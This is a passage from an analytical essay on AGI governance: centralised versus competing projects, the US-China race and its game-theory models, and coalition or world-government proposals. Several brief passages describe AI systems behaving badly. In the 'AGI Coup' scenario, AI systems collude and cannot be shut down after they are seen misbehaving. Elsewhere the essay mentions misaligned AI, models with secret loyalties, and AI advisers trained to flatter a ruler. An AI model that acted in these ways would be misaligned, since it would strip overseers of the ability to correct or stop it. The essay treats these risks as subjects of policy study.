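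The accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* calls it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves". The White House was considering turning it into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

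A president who can get six competitors to sign the same commitments without a vote in Congress clearly has influence, but a company that ignored those commitments would not be breaking the law. The accord also adds more people who can inspect the companies' work than people who can block it. An auditor whom the company can dismiss cannot veto its executives' decisions. The accord's controls apply to the companies, not to what the government might do with their AI, which is what the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about.

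### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

A government could avoid bargaining with several companies by merging them. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that no start-up can handle superintelligence, because a private company couldn't keep out Chinese spies and its chief executive would hold power without having been elected. He would rather have a military chain of command under a president, checked by Congress and the courts, because those institutions have lasted more than two centuries.

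Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement looser than outright nationalisation. It might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with aircraft makers such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin, with the leading researchers moving to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a prediction. He thinks the government will step in once it understands what AI can do, whatever anyone recommends.

The 2026 rulings partly support his confidence in the courts. Lin stopped an action that she found illegal. But the appeals judges wrote that, when AI is used in war, "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges were deferring to the executive about one supplier among several. If there were a single national project, the same deference could extend to all of the country's most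 advanced AI.

### Hadshar and Davidson on centralising

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines what would change if the government merged all AGI projects or shut down every one except the leader. By "western" they mostly mean American, because they see no plausible developers outside the United States and China. They compare the effects on racing, security against theft and the concentration of power.

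A single project would have no domestic competitor, so it could spend more time on safety. Hadshar and Davidson think the gain might be modest. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety by giving companies a reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

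A centralised national project could either lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. Pooling the country's chips might speed up American research and lengthen the lead, giving the project time to pause and check its AI. But a large project would be bureaucratic and might innovate less, and China might centralise in response or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause, however long its lead.

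The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target, and spies would start sooner. If it grew very large, it might have more buildings and employees to protect than the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising would do more to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources for a serious attempt and would have the strongest motive. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, though they say they are not security experts.

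They are most confident about how merging the projects would affect power. A merger would remove the competitors best able to spot wrongdoing, such as a secret loyalty in a model. It would also remove the strongest reason to sell advanced AI to the public, since companies now release good products partly to keep up with each other. The merged project would also be closer to the government, because a president who would otherwise divide their attention among five companies could give all of it to one.

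To compensate, designers could limit the project to basic training and safety tests, and have it license models slightly behind the best to private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last. A company with rivals has to keep selling or it loses customers to them, but only the policy would keep a monopoly selling, and by then the monopoly might be strong enough to ignore it.

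They tentatively conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. They are more confident that the answer is unclear, and that how well either arrangement is carried out matters more than which one is chosen. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, below 10 percent. A reader who puts it at 50 percent could accept almost everything else in the essay and still want one careful project.

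### More projects, more chances to fail

A critic in the comments argued for having few AGI projects, comparing each AGI built to a ball drawn from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs. More projects mean more draws, and a single misaligned AI could be fatal because attacking humanity is easier than defending it. In the critic's view, having an aligned AI three months earlier wouldn't help much. The critic wants each AI inspected carefully, and wants an aligned one to do safety research before anyone builds another.

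Davidson answered that one responsible company might save the rest by finding a way to align powerful AI and sharing the method, or by producing experiments that convinced everyone of the danger. He thinks this would become less likely if the government closed four of today's five leading companies at random. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

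Simple arithmetic supports both of them. If five independent projects each had a 40 percent chance of building an aligned AI, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one succeeded and a 99 percent chance that at least one failed. Which figure matters depends on whether aligned systems could contain a misaligned one. Davidson expects that they could for the next few years but concedes that this could reverse when AI can design weapons that end the world. This is a large concession, because a decisive strategic advantage would probably come at about that stage. The projects also would not be independent in practice, because companies use similar methods and might all make the same mistake.

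The critic also doubted that companies would share a solution with their competitors, having seen no sign of a race to the top on safety. Davidson replied that many companies' missions would favour sharing. He added that even a company that kept its method secret could use its aligned AI to test other people's systems.

The critic and Davidson disagree partly over what "centralisation" means. The critic counts strict licensing of training runs as centralisation, because one body would decide who may train what. Davidson uses the term only for a single project with sole control of the technology. Both would get much of what they want if there were several companies and each needed permission from a public body before training a much stronger model.

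### Whether a single project is inevitable

Some people expect a national project to happen anyway, partly because costs are rising, so they favour a well-designed one. Davidson and Hadshar reply that rising costs will reduce the number of companies but needn't reduce it to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and the government can get involved through defence contracts without merging companies.

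If one company automated its research first and left the others behind, its decisive strategic advantage could by itself centralise everything. Davidson and Hadshar would require the leader to give others cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its strongest. They believe that such measures, done well, could make a decisive advantage very unlikely. But selling weights weakens security, because each buyer gives spies another place to steal them from. It could preserve competition at home while shortening the country's lead over its rivals.

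### Three possible outcomes

A company head could take full control only by overpowering the government or bringing it under their influence. No constitution would limit this person's term or determine their successor. The company's board would have the formal power to dismiss them, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but Altman was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The employees could decide that dispute because the company was worth little without them. If AI did their work, whoever controlled the computers would decide a similar dispute.

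A president in charge of a single project would start with legal authority and would not need to seize power by force. The president could put the project's AI into the army, the tax office and the police by ordinary orders, and officials who would resist a coup might never see a clear moment to act. Voters could still remove the president for as long as the president let elections decide who held office. But an election could also pass a project designed around one trustworthy president to a less trustworthy one.

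With several companies under public oversight, no single person would hold the advantage. Using it against another country would take the agreement of companies, officials and legislators, and any of them could refuse. However, one of the companies would be more likely to build a misaligned AI, and the country would be less likely to be able to act quickly on its lead. The oversight would have to be independent of the president. If the president could dismiss the people who license new models, or punish any company that turned down a request, the companies would act as one project even though they remained separate businesses. The overseers would therefore need secure terms in office, and legal authority over the government's use of AI as well as the companies'.

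## Whether it matters if the United States or China is first

Independent oversight takes time to set up, and many Americans fear that China would use that time to get ahead. They think even a poorly supervised American holder would be better than a Chinese one. Their argument has four premises:

1. Either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI.
2. The Chinese state would use it for repression at home and domination abroad.
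3. An American holder would stay bound by law and elections.
4. Racing does not add more danger than it removes.

The argument has influenced American policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, was among the people behind the October 2022 chip export controls. Concern about AGI spread through the Biden administration after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In July 2025 the Trump administration called its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race".

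### Whether Beijing is trying to build AGI

If China is not trying to build AGI, the United States could slow down without being overtaken. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers four competing interpretations of Chinese policy and finds some truth in each. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

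Analysts can draw opposite conclusions about China's AI priorities from the same event. In April 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, held a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* quotes his call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and interprets the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes state television's headline about the session, which called for "an application-oriented approach", and concludes that Beijing cares far more about getting AI into widespread use than about AGI.

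Jamestown has better evidence than the speech. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new institute to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human. A 2023 city plan called for "new paths" to AGI, including systems modelled on the brain, and Shanghai started its own programme in 2025.

Other parts of Jamestown's case depend on translation. The Chinese phrase for AGI begins with *tongyong*, which also means "general-purpose". When the industry ministry told officials in June 2025 to plan for "general large models" in manufacturing, it may have meant only models that can do many jobs, as today's chatbots can. Jamestown takes the instruction as a sign that AGI had entered the core of industrial strategy. In the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying,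 a professor at Tongji University, says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He says China treats AGI as a capability to spread through the economy, whereas Americans treat it as the end point of building ever better models.

Spending figures support Lu's description. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan's (2026) testimony to a US House committee, reports that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan says Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and government services, and are not aiming for AGI. They do have something like a Manhattan Project, but it aims to make China self-sufficient in chips.

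Chinese companies' low spending on giant models is weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons. American export controls limit how many advanced chips these companies can buy, so they might spend more if they could. Some Chinese researchers also doubt that larger language models lead to AGI. They think machines will have to learn from the physical world, through robots and self-driving cars, as an article in *American Affairs* explains. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) finds that China supports such work both for profit and as a route to AGI.

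Chinese companies have also stated more ambitious goals than those in their government's documents. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Companies are building AGI in the United States too, so the lack of a state crash programme doesn't rule out China getting there first. But it does weaken the claim that Beijing is already racing as hard as it can. An article in The Wire China goes further and describes the AGI race as one between American companies, which justify it by invoking the threat of a Chinese AGI.

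In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese government to "wake up" once AI earns enormous revenues and starts to replace software engineers, so his argument doesn't depend on what Beijing wants today. He compares China to Google, which looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. This is plausible, but an American crash programme would be one of the most likely things to wake Beijing up, so the United States could cause the race it was preparing for.

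### One race or several

Some critics think "race" is the wrong description even if both countries want AGI. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl (2026), a former Pentagon official, describes separate contests over the best models, computing power, global standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. Leading in one doesn't guarantee leading in the others. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, but China could still lead in spreading cheaper models abroad and putting AI into machines. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country ahead in different fields.

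China already leads in some areas. Chan reports that developers download Chinese models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, more often than American ones. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China also added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, which matters because American AI companies are running short of electricity.

CNAS adds that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power. The AGI would need to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which it might not always do. CNAS also warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither sudden nor visible. Governments might then not know which of them had it, and one could act on a false belief that its rival had reached it first.

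These points count against the first premise if AI improves steadily. They are weaker against an intelligence explosion, because a country whose AI could do the work of engineers might use it to catch up in robotics, chips and energy. Kahl notes that the best American and Chinese models are nearly equal at drafting text and answering customers, but that is little evidence of which could automate AI research. The several races could become one if a single capability decided all the others, and Aschenbrenner thinks automated research is that capability. Kahl's analysis gives reasons to expect delays in factories and power supply, which would give the country that is behind time to respond.

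### What a Chinese holder might do

The second premise makes one claim about China and another about the rest of the world, and the claim about China is much better supported. Aschenbrenner points to the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong's freedoms, mass surveillance, and police who summon the parents of students protesting abroad. He expects a dictator with superintelligence to use robot police and very accurate lie detectors to make rebellion impossible. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, partly for similar reasons. A government that already represses people in these ways would probably do so more with better tools.

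But China does not need to be first to do this, because a government can use AI against its own citizens even when a rival's AI is as good or somewhat better. An American lead would protect people in China only if the United States used it to interfere there. Aschenbrenner proposes instead that, once the United States was clearly going to win, it offer China a guarantee of noninterference in exchange for accepting rules on safety and weapons. Chinese repression could continue under that deal. China's record at home therefore supports the case for racing mainly as evidence of how it might treat other countries.

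Aschenbrenner writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP." His best evidence of those intentions is Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that Beijing claims and has threatened to take by force. He also says China openly seeks a world order with itself at the centre.

Chinese officials describe their aims differently. In July 2026 Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, writes that Beijing has repeatedly shown it is open to talks on AI safety. Xiao thinks treating China only as a rival leaves too little room to work on shared dangers such as AI-designed diseases.

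Neither an official speech nor an essay from a state university shows what China would do if nobody could stop it. The present restraint of China and the United States is also weak evidence of what either would do in that position, because other countries can now retaliate.

China might also use a decisive advantage to take Taiwan, settle its border disputes by threat and punish foreign critics, but leave most countries to run their own affairs. CNAS worries about a less violent form of influence, through the digital infrastructure that China sells abroad. These outcomes would be terrible for some countries and tolerable for others, so governments outside the United States may disagree with Washington about how much risk is worth taking to prevent a Chinese lead.

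### Whether an American holder would stay bound by law

Aschenbrenner favors democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and so trusts systems that can experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. His case therefore doesn't depend on Americans having better values. It is the best reason to prefer that the United States gain the advantage first, but it holds only if American institutions can meet the demanding condition of continuing to correct mistakes after one of them has gained overwhelming power.

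Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence lets the United States overpower China's army, it also lets whoever controls it overpower everyone else in the United States. That might be one company, one project leader or part of the security services. Liberal democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people. A race makes this worse because it pushes the work into secrecy and leaves the public no time to decide how to govern superintelligence. If nobody can design a superintelligence that answers to democratic institutions, Katzke and Futerman think the best result available may be "enlightened despotism".

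The courts gave Anthropic only partial protection from the Pentagon in 2026, and even that depended on officials obeying the judge who ruled for the company. If AI replaced officials and soldiers, judges could count on fewer people to obey them.

If Davidson's rough estimate of a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is right, the third premise is still probably true. But Amodei says some legal safeguards in democracies are already eroding.

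American law also protects Americans much better than it protects foreigners. People in Brazil or Indonesia can't vote for the American president and have little standing in American courts. In January 2026 American forces captured the president of Venezuela, which shows that elections at home don't prevent an American president from using force abroad. The deal that Aschenbrenner would offer China has the same problem. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could promise noninterference, but nobody else could make it keep the promise, and a later president might not want to keep it.

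The third premise still has some force as a comparison. An American holder would start with independent courts, opposition parties and a free press, while a Chinese holder would start with almost none of these. How much this difference matters depends on how many of the American institutions would survive the race.

### Why the race could defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman criticise the case for racing while granting its two main assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that a country racing on these assumptions would have to get past three dangers in turn.

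First comes war. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman say the United States could avoid this risk in only three ways:

- China might fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no need to race.
- The United States might hide its project, but the data centres, power use and movements of researchers would be very hard to conceal.
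- China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and neither country would have time for safety.

The third way conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it can slow down at critical moments. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a lead that comfortable gives China its strongest reason to attack. The United States won't keep its lead if China can steal the research, but preventing theft makes sabotage or an attack more attractive to China.

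Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be a catastrophe for the country that built it. Control would also be harder than usual. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up. Engineers would then have little time to develop new safety methods. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes AI can give a country a decisive advantage should think loss of control more likely, but they take no position on how likely it is in general.

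The last danger is that power becomes concentrated at home. A country could avoid war and keep control of its AI, but still lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

The argument is strongest on loss of control, because the speed that would make an advantage decisive also makes the AI harder to test. It is weaker on war, because a Chinese government that expected to lose the race might still be afraid to attack a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman answer that it might try a cyberattack or a limited strike, hoping to avoid full retaliation. They cite a war game about AI races in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Real governments have been more cautious than players in a game, and the United States never attacked the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programmes. The danger of war is serious, but the paper doesn't show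 that war is nearly certain.

### How Chinese scholars see an American lead

Chinese writing supports at least part of the argument about war. Qi Haotian, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that AI could help the stronger country find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. Doing so would then be "both a possibility and a temptation". The weaker country might decide it had to use its weapons before it lost them. To reduce the danger, Qi suggests a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China already has a policy of no first use, though Katzke and Futerman note that its recent nuclear build-up has made some observers doubt it.

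Qi expects neither country to make voluntary concessions on military AI, and fears they will "win the race but lose security". Unusually, the essay treats China's motives much like America's. Qi writes that both countries want to use the technology to change the balance in their own favour, not just preserve it.

Xiao worries more about accidents. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may mistake a malfunction for an attack. Lu thinks the American approach is good at producing breakthroughs but risky, because it depends on a few companies and one technical method. If that method stops working, the United States will find it harder to switch to another.

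China is behind in the most advanced models and would gain from an American slowdown, so it has an interest in saying that racing is dangerous. That is a better reason to discount its appeals for cooperation than to discount the fear of a first strike, which American strategists share.

### When mutual restraint is stable

Whether two rivals can avoid a race depends on what each gains by cheating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models this as a simple game in which two countries each choose to develop AGI cautiously or fast. One of them is certain to get it first and receives A, while the other receives B. If either country goes fast, both lose c because of the extra danger. If only one goes fast, the cautious country still has a chance x of getting AGI first, where x is less than one half.

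Mutual restraint is stable when neither country would gain by being the only one to speed up:

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and a cautious country has a one in four chance of beating a fast one. The right-hand side is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. The table shows one country's average payoff when the extra danger reduces payoffs by 1, which is too little to make restraint stable, and when it reduces them by 3.

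| This country | Its rival | Payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fast | Cautious | 8 − c | 7 | 5 |
| Cautious | Fast | 4 − c | 3 | 1 |
| Fast | Fast | 6 − c | 5 | 3 |

When the danger subtracts 1 point from a country's payoff, going fast is better whatever the rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries go fast and get 5 points each, although they would have got 6 each by being cautious. When the danger subtracts 3 points, a country does better by being cautious if it trusts its rival to be cautious, but should still go fast if it expects its rival to, so the outcome depends on trust. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the real situation.

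A decisive strategic advantage would make the gap between winning and losing enormous, which would make cheating more tempting. In this example, restraint is stable only if the expected harm from the extra danger is more than a quarter of that gap, however large the gap is. If a catastrophe were as bad for a country as losing the race, going fast would have to raise the chance of catastrophe by more than 25 percentage points for restraint to be stable. If a catastrophe were five times as bad, an increase of more than 5 points would be enough. So a government that sees rule by its rival as no better than extinction is much harder to persuade not to race.

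In Katzke and Futerman's example, such a government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if inspections lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 percent, it would do better to hold back.

The two papers also mean different things by restraint. In the RAND game, cautious countries still develop AGI, and one of them still loses. In *The Manhattan Trap*, restraint means that neither country builds superintelligence, so neither ends up at the other's mercy. That makes restraint much more attractive, especially since Katzke and Futerman assume that governments want security rather than dominance. If Qi is right that both countries hope to change the balance in their favour, that assumption is too optimistic, and both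 are more tempted to cheat than Katzke and Futerman suppose.

### Repetition, sabotage and first strikes

Governments can change course from year to year, so their choices resemble a repeated game. When such games go on indefinitely, players often cooperate because each can punish the other later. The prospect of AGI weakens this threat, because the round in which one country cheats may be the last. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easiest when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and countries gain more from caution than from racing in the meantime.

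Suppose the numbers above hold, the danger cost is 1, and each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent in each round, a cautious country would need to earn about 0.11 more per round than it could by going fast. At 50 percent, it would need to earn 1 more. Even the smaller figure may be hard to reach, since companies that develop AI faster usually earn more from it. Governments would therefore find it easier to agree on restraint early, when they have the least evidence that they need it.

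Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It starts with a single-round game in which cooperation between the United States and China brings the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the competition more intense and less stable. Cooperation to stop the spread of AGI becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse and AI that does not do what its makers intended.

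In the RAND models, shared danger makes restraint possible, but neither model measures how large the danger is. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the two countries are also identical and see the same risks, while real governments may differ. A leader who thinks AI is easy to control will see a prisoner's dilemma where a more worried rival sees a trust dilemma, and the worried country can't safely hold back alone.

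Some strategists reject the choice between racing and restraint. Sarah Kreps, in a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster development could stabilise relations between the powers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States build defences against an opponent's AI so that it can survive the transition however fast it comes. Good defences would reduce what a country loses by coming second, which makes restraint easier in the RAND game.

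### Whether the two governments could trust each other

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, one country could break the agreement in secret and win before the other reacted.

Katzke and Futerman reply that inspections only have to make each government confident enough that the other is complying. Inspections tend to fail when a weapon looks like a civilian product, or when checking for it would expose other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to avoid both problems, because it would need unusually large data centres that a country could keep apart from its armed forces. This is the weakest step in their case for an agreement, because companies now train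 the most advanced models in commercial data centres and sell them to the public. Inspectors would therefore have trouble telling a forbidden project from work on a commercial product.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese text says "AI". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the countries would share testing methods but keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that after a summit in Shenzhen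 that November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

An incident channel could help with the accidents that Xiao fears. Shared testing methods might give both governments a similar view of the dangers, which the RAND game assumes they have. None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, so they don't yet test whether restraint would last.

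In case diplomacy fails, CNAS recommends that US officials run a simulated crisis to work out when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and that they prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. It also calls for diplomatic channels with Beijing. A Chinese planner reading these recommendations would find support for the view that the country in second place has to consider sabotage.

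### Which premises carry the disagreement

Almost everyone in this debate expects a Chinese holder of a decisive strategic advantage to be repressive at home. They disagree more about what it would do abroad. But even a moderate chance of domination would be a good reason to prefer that China not be first, though this preference doesn't by itself justify a race.

Most of the disagreement is about the first and fourth premises. Kahl and CNAS doubt that a lead in AI would give either country lasting dominance. If they are right, the United States can compete without treating every month as decisive. Aschenbrenner and *The Manhattan Trap* both assume that a lead would give lasting dominance, but they reach opposite conclusions about racing. They disagree about whether a government can keep a long lead without provoking an attack, and whether it could detect a rival cheating on an agreement.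 Stronger evidence for a decisive advantage would not settle that dispute, because such an advantage would make winning more valuable and trying to win more dangerous.

The third premise deserves more attention. A better comparison is between China's government and whatever government the United States would have after a secret, hurried project had given a few people overwhelming power. Advocates of racing usually compare China's government with American democracy as it is now. Stronger checks on the project would make an American victory worth more, and would be worth having even if China turned out not to be racing.

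## What changes if several countries share control

Other governments could also check an American holder of a decisive advantage if the United States shared control of the most advanced AI with them. A coalition would let more people refuse, but it might be slow, and it might rule everybody outside it. Alternatively, several powers could have advanced AI without any of them dominating.

### RAND's eight scenarios

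In a 2025 RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe eight scenarios for how AGI could change the balance of power. They reviewed earlier writing, drafted the scenarios, and revised them after interviewing 26 people, including AI researchers, foreign policy thinkers and former officials. The scenarios differ in whether one developer leads or several compete closely, and in who gains power as a result.

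| | The US gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One leading developer | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues chose these illustrations for the size of their effects, not their likelihood. They asked the interviewees which outcomes seemed most likely, but report common themes instead of a count of the answers.

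In "The New '90s", American companies build AGI in close partnership with the US government. AI turns out to be better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control of development and stops the technology from spreading. Foreign developers fall more than a year behind, and the US government decides who gets access.

In "Authoritarian Advantage", China gains the advantage without winning a war. It adopts AI faster than the democracies, which struggle with unemployment and unrest, and it gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology and infrastructure. AI advisers also solve a problem for dictators, whose subordinates tend to tell them what they want to hear. This assumes the AI advisers are truthful, but a ruler who punishes bad news might train an AI to avoid it too.

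"The AGI Coup" begins with a few companies racing to deploy AI before their safeguards work. The AI systems cooperate with each other and become so essential that people can't turn them off, even after noticing them misbehave.

In the coalition scenario, the United States leads a group of allies, but no joint body controls the AI. Developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, and defensive uses keep pace with offensive ones. The United States and its allies then pull ahead by restricting chip exports and agreeing on common rules. The scenario differs from "The New '90s" partly because AI doesn't favour attackers, so the US government has less reason to take control of it.

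### Why the first AGI project might govern the world

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers a coalition that shares control. By default, the project's governing board would decide what rules its AGI follows and what the AGI should do when those rules are unclear. If a large intelligence explosion gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, the board would become a de facto world government, even if nobody had planned that. It could disarm other countries, stop them from building superintelligence and claim the resources of space. It would give up this power only if it chose to.

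MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because its own government could take it over first. A government project doesn't face that risk, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until the leading country shared its model weights. A coalition would be harder to pressure in this way if it included the countries that make the equipment.

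A coalition is less likely than a single government to end up under a dictator, but more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because some of the countries that could have stopped it are now members. Those countries now influence the coalition by voting rather than by resisting it from outside, so the voting rules matter a great deal.

MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively favour a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes and an explicitly temporary charter. They claim only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more attractive, and they acknowledge that government control could itself concentrate power.

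### Whether a coalition would prevent a dictatorship

A footnote in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), the forum version of the note, gives a simple model. If the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of wanting to become an autocrat, and four leaders would have to conspire to take over the project, the chance that all four want to become autocrats is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

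This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent, but a war scare or a political movement could affect several countries at once. Suppose each leader has a 60 percent chance of wanting autocracy in a crisis and about a 16 percent chance otherwise. If the chance of a crisis is one in ten, the average is still 20 percent. The chance that all four want autocracy is then about 1.3 percent, roughly eight times as high as if their ambitions were independent but still much lower than the 20 percent chance for a single leader.

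A commenter on the forum post raised a similar problem. People often agree more with some foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so voters might treat national elections as contests for control of the world government, and one political camp could win in several countries.

### Why not include every country

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that most of the benefit comes from moving from one ruler to a coalition, and much less from then including everyone. They count the people represented in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people adds eight orders of magnitude, and going from there to eight billion, a factor of 80, adds about two more.

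The note gives the second step as one order of magnitude because that step starts from "hundreds of millions" of people. The eight countries described in the note as most likely to join have about 750 million people in total, so one is correct for that group, but the first step is then nearly nine orders of magnitude.

Counting this way values going from one ruler to ten as much as going from 800 million people to eight billion. MacAskill and Hadshar count this way because they care about the diversity of moral views, which grows more slowly than the number of people. But their eight countries are all fairly rich and allied with the United States. Adding India, Nigeria and Indonesia would probably increase the diversity of views more than you would expect from the head count. The people left out would have the most to lose if the coalition's values became permanent.

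The note also argues that a global democracy might be more likely to become authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of military rule or a strong leader for their own country. In the countries likely to join the coalition, the figure was 31 percent.

The survey appears to be the one in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew counted everyone who approved of military rule, a leader who can ignore parliament and the courts, or both. The median country's figure was 31 percent, the same as the note's figure for the coalition. Support ranged from 8 percent in Sweden to 85 percent in India.

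The 64 percent figure therefore seems to be an average weighted by population. India has about two fifths of the people in the surveyed countries, and without it the average would be about 49 percent. Weighting by population would make sense if everyone in the world had one vote, but the survey didn't cover China or Russia.

The survey is weak evidence that a global democracy would turn authoritarian, mainly because Pew asked people how they would like their own country to be governed. An Indian who wants a strong leader for India may strongly object to one for the world, particularly a foreigner. Pew also asked an open question about how to improve democracy, and the share of people who suggested replacing it reached 1 percent in only three countries. MacAskill and Hadshar argue more convincingly that a global democracy would be hard to achieve, since the United States would be very reluctant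 to give up so much power.

They fix the votes because populations could grow very quickly after AGI, especially if digital minds counted as citizens. With one vote per person, the fastest-growing country could take control. With one vote per country, people in small countries would have far more influence than Americans. Fixed weights avoid both problems, but could become badly out of date as populations changed. The forum commenter pointed out that fixing each country's votes doesn't stop a fast-growing faction from taking over a member country.

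### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's preferred model for a coalition is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies signed interim agreements in 1964 that gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and guaranteed that it would always have at least 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American votes, so the United States had to win over some of the Europeans. The network reached every continent by 1969. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent.

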